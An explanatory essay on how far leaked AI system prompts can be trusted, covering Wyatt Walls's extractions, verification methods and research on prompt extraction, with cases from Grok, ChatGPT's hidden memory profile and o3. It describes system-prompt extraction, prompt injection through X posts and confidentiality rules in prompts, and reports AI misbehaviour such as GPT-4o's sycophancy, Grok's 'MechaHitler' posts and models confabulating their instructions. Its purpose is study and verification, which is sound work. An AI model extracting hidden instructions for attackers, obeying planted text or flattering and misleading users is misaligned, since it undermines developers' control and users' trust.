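# How reliable are extracted system prompts? The leaks posted by Wyatt Walls

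## What an extracted system prompt is and how it can be checked

Wyatt Walls, whose Bluesky profile gives "Tech lawyer" as an occupation (Walls, 2025), publishes the hidden instructions of AI chatbots. Walls gets a model to repeat the text that its maker placed before the conversation, then posts the result, mostly on X under the handle @lefthanddraft. The Bluesky profile links to an account on GitHub, a site for sharing files and code, which holds longer extracts such as one from OpenAI's o3 model. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* described Walls as an "AI and law-focused user" when it covered a post about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Other posts concern ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can also make up a convincing set of instructions, so it is unclear from a post alone how much of it is real.

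A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, compares it to a model's settings. It may set the tone of the replies or describe tools such as web search, and it may also supply facts too recent for the training data. Breunig counted 16,739 words in a system prompt that another user had extracted from Claude in May 2025, compared with 2,218 in the one for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT.

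"Extraction" means both getting a model to repeat its system prompt and the text that results. A model can often repeat the prompt word for word because the prompt is part of its context, the single sequence of text it works from when it writes a reply. The context also holds the tool descriptions, any stored notes about the user and the conversation so far. Copying a passage from the context is easy for a language model, much easier than recalling one from training. Markers show where the system prompt ends, but they do not stop the model from copying it. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave GPT-4 their own prompts and then tried to extract them. They recovered at least nine tenths of the text in 86% of cases, and every sentence exactly in 63%.

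### Four claims in one leak

Anyone who posts an extraction as "the system prompt" is claiming that the instructions exist, that the wording is exact, that the text is complete, and that the company wrote it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

People can detect a hidden system prompt without being able to confirm its wording, as a case from August 2025 shows. Developers can use OpenAI's models through an API, a programming interface separate from the ChatGPT app, and supply their own system prompts. The programmer Simon Willison, in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025), asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer. The model could not have learned that date from its training data, so OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text. For the wording, Willison relied on an extraction by another user, Tommy Hughes, which he suspected was accurate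 but could not confirm. The extraction was certainly incomplete. In the version Willison printed, one sentence breaks off after saying that the output "may need to be parsed by code or displayed". A copy in a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI* (2025), has the full sentence, as well as a line about the model's knowledge cutoff that is missing from Hughes's copy.

An extracted system prompt may include text that the company did not write, although authorship is the claim readers most easily take for granted. A model's context also holds text from other sources, such as a user's saved preferences or a web page the model has just read, and the model may reproduce some of it along with the system prompt. A model can also mistake the company's text for the user's. When Walls extracted a copyright reminder that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sometimes adds to users' messages, Claude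 attributed the reminder to Walls.

### How a leak can mislead

A model may confabulate a system prompt, inventing plausible text and presenting it as fact. Zhang and colleagues note that language models can write prompts about as good as the ones people write, so good writing isn't evidence that an extracted prompt is real. The security researcher Johann Rehberger encountered such inventions while studying ChatGPT. A model can also invent only part of a prompt. JustAsk (2026), an online gallery of extracted prompts, compared some of its texts with leaked source code and found one whose output format included "brief reasons" that were not in the source.

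A model can also reproduce a real prompt inaccurately. It may paraphrase, which can change an instruction, for example by replacing "never" with "avoid". It may skip sections, which is easy to miss in a prompt of many thousands of words. It may also misplace a passage, so that a rule meant for one tool appears to apply to every conversation.

A model asked for its instructions may recite an earlier version or even another company's prompt, because extracted prompts circulate on the web and companies train models on web text. According to JustAsk, Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, occasionally began its answer with GPT-4's known preamble before correcting itself. A model with web search could also find a leaked prompt online without having memorised it. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, discussed a text that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time,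 had given as its own prompt. He thought the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching, but saw no way to tell.

Extractions can also differ because companies revise their prompts and vary them by feature. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the public versions of Claude's prompts represent one form of the core text, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats get something different. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared extractions from Claude 3 Sonnet with a copy of its prompt that was already public. The extractions agreed with one another, but all of them lacked three sentences of the public text and contained an extra one about links and videos. The researchers thought it plausible that the extractions were right and that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the nine days between the public copy and the extractions. They may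 well be right, but the results would have looked the same if the model had consistently left out those three sentences and made up the extra one.

A company could also plant a decoy, a false prompt for the model to give on request, and some users have suspected one in GPT-5. But unless the company trains the model to do this, the instruction to use the decoy has to be in the same context as the real prompt, where somebody may extract it too.

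### The checks

The easiest check is to extract the text several times, in fresh conversations and with differently worded requests, and compare the results. Text that a model makes up tends to vary between attempts, so exact agreement over a long passage is strong evidence that the model didn't make it up. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, tried a few approaches, got the same result from each and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. That conclusion is reasonable for a short text that OpenAI made little effort to hide. But a decoy or a memorised older prompt would also produce matching results, and the check can't reveal a section that the model leaves out every time.

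A cross-user check compares extractions by different people on different accounts, which removes the influence of any one person's history. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and in May 2025 Walls warned that one extraction might be working only because the account's history was full of material about extracting system prompts. The check is most useful when the second person has not pasted the first person's text into the chat to ask whether it is genuine, because the model may simply confirm text it has been shown. A mismatch between two accounts is weak evidence that either extraction is wrong, because the company may have given them different prompts.

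Willison's question about the date is another type of check, which compares the model's output with facts the user can verify. He repeated it with his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and the model gave the correct date in French, so OpenAI's hidden text was still present alongside his. Because the date changes daily, a correct answer is strong evidence that the date is in the context. But a correct date at the top of a leak isn't evidence that the text below it is accurate.

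Testing a model's behaviour checks a leak's content more closely, because a model given an unusual instruction ought to act on it. Hughes's text set "desired oververbosity" to 3 out of 10. Willison asked GPT-5 through the API what its oververbosity setting was and got a reply of about 3 out of 10. The result is suggestive, but his question supplied the odd word, and a low number is a natural guess for a model that writes tersely. He also searched GitHub for the phrase and found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before. This makes it more likely that OpenAI uses such wording, but also that a model could have picked it up in training. Behaviour is also limited as evidence because training can produce the same habits without any instruction, and many different wordings would produce them equally well.

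Only a statement or publication by the developer that confirms the text can properly settle who wrote it. Not all developers provide this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic shared prompts for several Claude models and that xAI regularly released Grok's on GitHub, while OpenAI, Google and Meta shared none for their frontier systems. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

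Even the system prompts that companies publish can be incomplete. Willison had pointed out that Anthropic's did not include the descriptions of Claude's tools. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its system prompt, but Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts. So a published prompt can confirm a leaked sentence, but a leaked sentence may be genuine even if it is missing from the published version.

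### What a match is worth

Some arithmetic helps here, with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose a reader gives a leaked instruction a 50% chance of being real, and a second person then tries to extract it. If the instruction is real, the second text will match with a probability of 90%. If a model invented it, there is still a 5% chance that the same thing turns up again. After a match, the probability that the instruction is real is

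(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If the model saw an old leak in training, or if both people used wording that pushed it towards the same answer, an invented instruction might match half the time. Replacing 0.05 with 0.5 lowers the result to about 0.64. The two extractions may look identical in both cases, but the agreement is weaker evidence here because a false text could more easily have produced it.

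Agreement is therefore evidence only to the extent that the errors are independent. With the first set of numbers, each independent match multiplies the odds by 18, so a second one would raise the reader's confidence from 95% to above 99%. But a model that is reproducing an old leak will do so as faithfully on the twentieth attempt as on the first, so the later attempts add no evidence. A match on an unusual word such as "oververbosity", which two strangers are unlikely to get by chance, is also stronger evidence than a match on an instruction to be helpful and honest, which almost any invented system prompt would include.

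### Whether agreement tracks truth

In the 2023 work, Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts they already knew. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. When the estimate was high, the extraction did contain nine tenths of the text more than 90% of the time for five language models, and 80% of the time for a sixth, Alpaca-7B. Agreement therefore worked well as a test, but the prompts were short. One of the three collections excluded anything over 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and a text of that size has far less to leave out than the Claude prompt that Breunig measured.

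Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to newer systems in *Just Ask*, which covers 41 models and five agents inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The JustAsk gallery, which grew out of the paper, lists 45 systems. They gave each model a consistency score, which averages how close in meaning the extractions are when one approach is repeated and how close they are across different approaches. A score of 1 would mean the extractions were identical. All 41 models reached 0.7, the paper's threshold for success, but only 46% would have passed a threshold of 0.85. In tests with known prompts, the consistency score had a correlation of 0.94 with the true similarity between the extraction and the real prompt. The extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt xAI had published.

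These figures are weaker evidence that a leak is accurate than they seem. The scores compare meaning, not wording. The researchers judged that only 2% of the extractions, all from Grok, gave the actual text of a prompt, while 68% gave a basic identity and generic guidelines. Two generic descriptions of a polite assistant will resemble each other whether or not they came from a real prompt. Some of the 41 models may not have had much of a prompt to extract, because the team reached them through an API service, and the prompts in Anthropic's apps, for instance, do not apply to its API. The tests behind the 0.94 correlation, by contrast, always used a real prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 had a consistency score of 0.87 in the survey, but when the team gave it a known prompt, the text they extracted had a similarity of only 0.60 to the original. The two settings differ, so the comparison is loose, but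 extractions do seem to agree with each other more closely than they match the real prompt.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer as their own, most often OpenAI, even though all eleven had passed the consistency threshold. Six of them never named the right one under repeated and varied questioning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that where no public prompt exists, the score measures agreement across attempts, not accuracy.

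A better test became possible in March 2026, when a stray file in npm, a public registry of software packages, exposed the source code of Claude Code. The team compared it with the prompts they had extracted in January, and JustAsk puts the match at 85–95%. The best extraction missed only the words "pip install" in a list of restrictions, while the worst missed two entire sections and about 40% of the detailed points on code style. Some of these differences may reflect changes Anthropic made between January and March. But all five agents had scored at least 0.90 for consistency, so extractions with high consistency scores can still miss whole sections. None of the discrepancies listed in the gallery is a wholesale invention. The errors were mostly omissions and, to a smaller extent, changes in wording.

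## Grok: the instruction about Musk and Trump, and the companion prompt

Grok 3 was less than a week old when Walls posted its best-known hidden instruction. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), first published on 22 February and later updated, described earlier answers in which Grok called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation and listed Donald Trump first among people who deserved the death penalty. xAI responded to the death-penalty answers by adding an instruction to the prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok* (2025), pointed to a thread by Walls about a line, apparently this one, that appeared in the prompt between 20 and 21 February. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, later got Grok to show its instructions on the subject. If a user asked who deserved to die, Grok was to answer that as an AI it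 was "not allowed to make that choice".

### The line about Musk and Trump

On 23 February Walls posted another line: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which Latin Times (2025) embedded, Walls said the line came from the part of Grok's prompt that returns search results.

Walls was not the only person to report the instruction, and may not have been the first. VentureBeat credited Walls's screenshots, but Jackson (2025), in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"*, described a viral post by an unnamed X user who had asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and what instructions it followed in answering. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) described users who saw the line in Grok's visible reasoning after switching on its "Think"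 setting. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, referred only to "several X users". None of these accounts establishes who was first. The shortened link next to the screenshot in Walls's post could lead to somebody else's post.

Several people found the line, which makes the leak more credible. The wording is also clumsy enough that two users would be unlikely to get it by chance, and some of them saw it in the model's reasoning, not just when it recited its instructions. But Grok had a weakness that could have given all of them the same false text. On the day of Walls's post, Willison noted that Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts as part of every reply, and that instructions hidden in a post could change what it wrote. Someone could in principle have planted a fake rule on X for Grok to repeat to anyone who asked about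 misinformation. Once users were posting about the real line on X, Grok could also have picked it up from those posts.

The Decoder was suitably cautious in its first update on the leak, writing that Grok's search instructions "apparently" included the line and discussing what would follow "if confirmed". In a second update the same day, it reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, had confirmed the change. Most later coverage started from his admission. Nolan's article for Fortune opened with xAI blaming an employee, and Mezha's *Grok chatbot blocked replies claiming Musk and Trump were spreading misinformation*, a summary of The Verge's report, also relied on his explanation.

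Some journalists ran their own tests, but only after xAI had removed the line. Al-Sibai asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, and the instructions Grok gave included no demand to ignore sources. In a fact-check for Euronews, *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, Jones (2025) found that Grok now answered the question with Musk's name. These results are consistent with xAI's account of a reversal, but they could not show that the line had ever existed, because the tests would have had the same results if someone had invented it.

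Jones also asked Grok whether it had ever had such an instruction. Grok first denied it, then called the episode "a blip". Neither answer is good evidence. A new conversation contains only the current prompt, so Grok had no access to earlier versions, and it could have drawn on online reports of the episode.

Grok's behaviour was a poor guide to its prompt, even while the instruction was in force. In an archived conversation that Jones examined, Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for biggest disinformation spreader. Anyone who tested the leak by checking whether Grok followed the instruction might have concluded that the leak was fake. In April, by contrast, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump, however it phrased the question. The Decoder plausibly inferred a deliberate change, but it could not tell from the answers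 whether xAI had changed the prompt or the training.

### What Babuschkin confirmed

Babuschkin wrote on X that an employee had "pushed the change" without asking anyone to confirm it, because they thought it would help. He said that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to Jackson, Babuschkin added that code reviewers had missed the change.

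This confirms that the instruction was real and came from xAI, and it almost confirms the wording. In the posts the press quoted, Babuschkin referred to "the change" and "the problematic prompt" without repeating the line, but he was replying to people who were discussing it and did not dispute the text.

Babuschkin's admission that the instruction existed is more credible than his explanation of how it got there. xAI had no reason to admit to an embarrassing instruction that did not exist, but blaming a newcomer and clearing Musk served the company's interests. VentureBeat quoted Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asking whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Jones asked xAI to corroborate Babuschkin's account but had received no answer by publication.

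Babuschkin did not confirm the rest of the leaked prompt, or Walls's statement about where the line appeared. The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed* and VentureBeat placed it in the system prompt, while Walls and The Decoder placed it in the search instructions. If Walls and The Decoder were right, the rule may have applied only when Grok ran a search. The word "sources" fits that reading, but Babuschkin referred only to "the prompt".

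Babuschkin indirectly confirmed one other line, an instruction never to display the prompt. He had presented the visibility of Grok's prompt as a sign of xAI's openness, and The Decoder objected that the prompt contained this instruction. Babuschkin replied that it was there to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident. Mowshowitz found the explanation partly convincing, but pointed out that xAI could have told Grok to discuss its guidelines only when a user explicitly asked. He also noted that the line did not protect the prompt.

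When Babuschkin said that xAI was "keeping the prompts open", he meant that users could extract them from Grok. xAI was not yet publishing them, so readers had no official copy to compare with the leak. By July, the post in which he had written "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason" was gone from X, and Willison quoted it from a screenshot Jeremy Howard had taken.

### The Ani prompt

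On 14 July 2025 xAI launched Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app that acts like a jealous girlfriend. The same day, Walls quoted parts of Ani's instructions on Bluesky and called them a "very dark pattern".

Walls probably passed this text on rather than extracting it. The Bluesky posts don't mention an extraction, though Walls used the word freely when posting about o3 and Claude. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records that on 14 July the X user @techdevnotes posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions and character profile, and that another user, @nearcyan, posted a screenshot of a section. It doesn't give the times, so the order of the posts is uncertain. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a page on the first user's website, repeats much of the profile but doesn't explain how the site's owner obtained it.

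The text contains distinctive misspellings. In Walls's quotation, Ani is in a "commited, codepedent relationship" with the user and shouts "explitives" when jealous. The passage that Know Your Meme quotes from @techdevnotes also has the first two errors. Language models seldom misspell words in text they write themselves, so the errors suggest a human author. They also show that the copies have a common origin, but that could be xAI's prompt or a first post that the others copied.

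Better evidence comes from *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, an undated file that the GitHub user cyoungberg posted. It looks like settings for the Grok app. It includes Ani's prompt, with all three misspellings, and the passages Walls quoted match it word for word. The file also has unfilled placeholders where the software would insert the time of day, Ani's current state and an instruction about her voice. The voice instruction depends on a "romance meter", which scores how well the user is getting on with Ani. A score of 6 to 35 calls for a "happy, curious voice", and the next level for a "soft light hearted voice".

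A longer copy of the prompt, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, fills in the placeholders for Ani's current state and her voice but leaves the time of day blank. The sentence about a happy, curious voice appears exactly where the file has the slot for the voice instruction. The page also gives a Chinese version of the prompt, which has the instruction for the next level of the romance meter at the same point. In the English text, Ani has rules for presenting search results, while in the Chinese text she has no access to search. The two versions seem to come from separate conversations, at different stages of the relationship. A model making up a prompt could not have matched it to the slots in an app's settings file. A hoaxer could have constructed all of this, but it would have taken much more work than inventing a prompt.

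The comparison also shows small faults in the longer copy. It spells "expletives" correctly in one line and "explitives" in the next, so either the model or a person corrected one of the misspellings. It lacks the file's opening instruction to speak only English, and it ends with rules for spoken answers that are not in Ani's prompt in the file. It also omits a tag in angle brackets, so a sentence about an extended instruction "given to you in" runs straight into the text about Ani's voice.

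Web pages often treat such tags as formatting and hide them, so a leak can lose text after the model has reproduced it correctly. Willison described a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its system prompt, but later added that the interface might be at fault because it apparently failed to display the tags in the prompt.

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and other characters. TipRanks' *Grok's Various Role-Play Personalities Have Been Exposed Publicly* noted that TechCrunch had confirmed the exposure, and OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) lists TechCrunch's report under 18 August. Text taken from the company's website is much stronger evidence than a prompt repeated by a chatbot, because it hasn't passed through a model that could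 alter it.

The exposure shows that xAI had written a prompt for Ani, but it is weaker evidence for the exact words Walls quoted. 404 Media opened its report with the prompt for a "crazy conspiracist", so the word-for-word comparison still depends on cyoungberg's file. xAI could also have revised Ani's prompt in the month after her launch. The styles do match, since the conspiracist has an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and the file gives Bad Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda, a voice that is "EXAGGERATED and WILD".

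### Prompts that xAI published

By then xAI had started to publish some of Grok's prompts, following an incident in May 2025 when Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review, but this time, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, it did not disclose what the employee had changed. Grok said its prompt had asked it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but the article rightly called Grok an unreliable reporter. xAI's confirmation that somebody had tampered with Grok made the quoted instruction more plausible but did not confirm any of its wording. TechCentral reported that xAI, facing a "trust deficit", promised to make its system prompts public on GitHub.

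The published prompts soon proved incomplete. PolitiFact reported that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, a few days before Grok praised Hitler on X. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the update included an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another published instruction was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On 10 July Willison guessed that these two lines had caused the problem.

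Two days later, a statement from the Grok account blamed three different lines, which it said xAI had found through experiments and ablations (removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two concerned replies to posts on X and pushed Grok to match a post's tone and answer like a human. Willison had made a sensible guess from the official text in xAI's GitHub repository. He corrected his earlier article, noting that the repository did not include these prompts.

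Willison blamed xAI's manual publishing process and urged the company to update the repository automatically with each new prompt it deployed. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt change could explain the posts, because similar changes do not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. His objection is to xAI's account of the cause and gives no reason to doubt that the lines were in the prompt.

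xAI did publish its next changes, in mid-July. One of them bears directly on extraction. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction told Grok not to trust the web or X on questions about its own identity. So xAI had acknowledged that Grok sometimes took descriptions of itself from the internet, where leaked prompts also circulate.

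In July 2026 xAI went further and released the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the system prompts. Willison found the repository contained only one commit, or saved version, so readers can use it to check leaked prompts from that release but not from earlier versions.

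## ChatGPT: the hidden user profile and other leaked OpenAI prompts

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompts, so there is no official copy to compare with a leak. But some of the hidden text in ChatGPT's context describes the user, who can tell whether the description is right. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI greatly expanded that text by letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, not only the short notes it had saved. An update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) called the new material "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats" but did not explain what form the insights took or how they reached the model.

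### The profile

In May Walls posted a request on X that made ChatGPT print much of this material. Willison (2025) says in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that he first saw the request shared by Walls. Willison ran it on his own account and published the reply, lightly redacted, on 21 May. Its four sections covered how ChatGPT should answer him, what he had talked about, facts about him, and statistics on his use of the app. The profile gave his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and mentioned his fondness for pelicans. The statistics included ratings of some of his recent messages for "interaction quality", with 30 good and 9 bad.

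Willison had assumed that ChatGPT searched old conversations when needed. He changed his mind because of *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 5 May post on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger had asked ChatGPT three times about very specific conversations from a year or so earlier, and it had no information about them. He concluded that OpenAI builds a profile of each user over time and adds it to the system prompt.

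Willison had already seen the effects of the new memory. Soon after the launch, he gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own output is unreliable, but Willison's request had not named the town, so the sign is good evidence that the name was somewhere in the context.

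The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the profile to a wider audience in June with his post *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. He quoted Willison at length, warned of "intimate surveillance", and said the model would occasionally get things wrong. He did not report running the request himself, so his post is not a second extraction.

### Willison's output and Rehberger's

Rehberger's post contains a second extraction. It was published a day before Walls's post, which can be dated to 6 May from the ID number in its link, so Walls may have known of Rehberger's work. Rehberger used OpenAI's o3 model and checked his findings on two accounts. The table compares some of Willison's statistics with those from one of Rehberger's accounts.

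| | Willison, iPhone app | Rehberger, test account in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the list of statistics | 12 | 17 |
| Age of the account | 237 weeks | 63 weeks |
| Average conversation depth | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Average message length | 3957.0 | 176.1 |
| Share of chats with gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116 | 9% | 10% |
| Days active in the last 1, 7 and 30 days | 2, 8 and 11 | 1, 6 and 12 |

The section names also match, but Willison listed them in his request, so ChatGPT might have printed them even if they weren't in its prompt. Rehberger got the same names when he asked for an overview of the whole prompt.

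The statistics are much better evidence. Both lists contain the same sentences with different values, including the warning that the user's location "may be inaccurate if, for example, the user is using a VPN". Both also contain gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116, apparently an internal model name, which two people's chatbots would not invent independently. The feature was only weeks old, so ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned any of this wording in training.

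The difference in length between the lists is also consistent with the entries being real. Rehberger had noticed that the website usually gave 17 entries and OpenAI's Mac app 12. Willison, on the iPhone app, also got 12. The five entries missing from his list all concern a web page or a screen, such as the page's dimensions and whether dark mode is on. A model making up statistics would be unlikely to leave out exactly the ones that seem to come from the browser.

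Willison could check many of the values himself, including his name, town and phone, and he disputed none of them. The profile mentioned carbon footprints of orchestras, which he recognised as his attempt to compare training a language model with sending a symphony orchestra on tour. The account age of 237 weeks in May 2025 dates the account to late 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. This is plausible because OpenAI already had accounts for developers who used GPT-3, and an invented number would probably have fitted ChatGPT's lifetime.

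Rehberger's less-used account served as a control. He had hardly used it until three or four weeks earlier, and its section of facts about the user contained only "Nothing yet." If ChatGPT had been inventing profiles to satisfy the request, it could easily have invented one here.

Rehberger also described a list of about 40 recent conversations, which Willison's request did not cover. On both accounts, the five newest entries gave the time to the second, while older ones gave only the hour. The list held the user's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Willison noted in *llm-memory* that Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products, reported the same thing in September. Khemani could have read Rehberger's post first, so his report is weaker confirmation than Willison's phone data.

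Walls worried that the request may have worked because of earlier chats about extracting prompts. Willison's success does not fully rule this out, because Willison also writes about system prompts. But David Vandervort, a reader of Schneier's blog, later got a profile too, and he said he used ChatGPT only for very specific things. Walls also noted that GPT-4o seemed to give the same content and was easier to use. Rehberger found the same, which makes it less likely that one model invented the profile.

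Walls also doubted that ChatGPT used much of the metadata, such as conversation depth and message length. Neither Willison nor Rehberger tested this. The Half Moon Bay sign suggests that ChatGPT used a fact about Willison, but an entry can be in the context without noticeably affecting the replies.

### Mistakes in the profile and in the copies

One line of Willison's statistics has him active "2 days in the last 1 day" and 8 days in the last 7, which is impossible. The output alone cannot show whether OpenAI's software miscounted or ChatGPT miscopied the numbers, but a miscount seems more likely because both figures are too high by exactly one. Software that counted calendar dates would produce this pattern, since 24 hours usually touches two dates and seven days usually touches eight. In Rehberger's copy, the statistics also begin with a warning that they "may be imprecise".

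That warning is missing from Willison's copy, although he printed the section in full. In other sections, each of Rehberger's entries has a confidence rating of "high", but the passages Willison quoted have no ratings. OpenAI may have changed the format in the two weeks between the posts. But Willison had asked for the text in a different format, and ChatGPT could have dropped the warning and the ratings while converting it.

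Rehberger found that ChatGPT invented things when it printed the system prompt. It sometimes moved facts from the later sections into the list of saved memories, as if he had asked ChatGPT to remember them. One overview described that list as "3 memory-wipe events", but no such events had happened, and ChatGPT has no record of wiped memories. Rehberger thought the model had inferred them from recent conversations in which he had discussed memory.

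Both errors concern the saved memories, the one part of this material that users could view in ChatGPT's settings. Rehberger could compare the extracted memories with the originals, but he couldn't do this for the rest of the profile, where similar errors would have been harder to spot. He warned that hallucinations might have made some of his findings inaccurate, but thought they were probably close because he had checked them on two accounts. That seems right for the structure of the profile, but the check is less reassuring about individual entries, which differ between accounts.

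A perfect copy could also contain false statements. Vandervort found wrong dates for several of his past conversations, one of them off by a year. As with Willison's activity line, the errors could have been in the profile itself or introduced in the copying.

### What OpenAI later confirmed

In June 2026 OpenAI replaced the system and described how the old one had worked. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT had been able since April 2025 to "automatically curate memories in the background by referencing chat history". This confirms the main point of Rehberger's analysis, that OpenAI builds the profile separately from the conversation in which ChatGPT uses it. OpenAI also named correctness among the problems it wanted the new version to fix, so it knew the memories could be wrong.

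OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* confirms a smaller detail, that ChatGPT may use the name on the user's account when the chat-history setting is on. Willison's and Rehberger's outputs both include a line that gives this name and says the user has not stated what they prefer to be called. The help page does not mention the section headings, the confidence ratings or the counts of good and bad interactions, so OpenAI has confirmed the profile's existence and purpose but not its wording.

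Users can now see more of what ChatGPT has learned about them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* described a new summary page that presents this information in prose under headings such as work and travel. Users can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory that influenced it.

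These displays are not a copy of the context. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. Someone who extracts a profile today can check its entries against the summary. A match supports an entry, but an entry missing from the summary may still be real.

In April 2025, OpenAI told users that they could ask ChatGPT what it remembered about them. But by that July, ChatGPT was refusing to repeat the sections word for word for another reader of Schneier's blog, on the grounds that they were "internal notes". It seems that ChatGPT would discuss its memories but had become less likely to print the text itself.

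### Willison on GPT-4o and study mode

By August 2025, Willison's blog had 46 posts tagged "system-prompts". In some of them he relied on text from other people instead of extracting it himself, so he had to judge how far to trust it.

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had released a first fix. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, asked whether anyone had copies from before and after the change. A well-known extractor, @elder_plinius, had both, and Willison published the differences. The old prompt told ChatGPT to "match the user’s vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

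A difference between two extractions may come from the copying rather than from an edit by the company. That risk was small here, because McLaughlin had said that OpenAI had changed something in response to the flattery, and the new sentence addresses flattery.

Willison, however, was wrong to present the old text as the prompt that caused the flattery. He later added that OpenAI had ruled out the phrase about the user's vibe as the cause. Other people had reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI's new wording was only a stopgap while it withdrew the updated model. By discussing whether the phrase was to blame, OpenAI all but confirmed that it was real.

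For ChatGPT's study mode, Willison had evidence beyond his matching extraction attempts. OpenAI had already announced that the mode ran on "custom system instructions" written with teachers and other specialists, so he knew before he started that such a prompt existed. The extracted rules also fit the behaviour OpenAI said it wanted, which included active participation and feedback. They tell ChatGPT to guide users with questions and hints and, in capitals, not to do their work for them.

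### The o3 prompt

Walls posted an extract of o3's system prompt on 22 May 2025 and remarked that OpenAI seemed keen to protect it, unlike GPT-4o's. Walls suggested that the company might want to hide o3's private reasoning or make misuse harder. Rehberger had also found that o3 sometimes refused his requests.

Others extracted o3's prompt within two weeks of Walls's post. *ChatGPT O3 System Prompt* (2025), a copy dated 5 June, contains an instruction that would explain the refusals. It forbids o3 to share the exact contents of any part of the system message "under any circumstances", though it allows a sentence or two on the gist. *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02* (SokolskyNikita, 2025), a copy from three days earlier posted on GitHub, has the same opening instructions about tone, with only the date changed. The opening includes the line about the user's vibe, so OpenAI seems to have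 kept it for o3 after removing it from GPT-4o's prompt.

On the web-search tool, the copy of 5 June closely matches the overview that Rehberger got from o3 on 30 April. The overview lists 12 commands for the tool. Ten of them are also commands in the June text, and the other two, "standings" and "schedule", are options of the sports command there. The simplest explanation is that o3 summarised a real tool description and got the structure slightly wrong, because such a close match would be very hard to invent.

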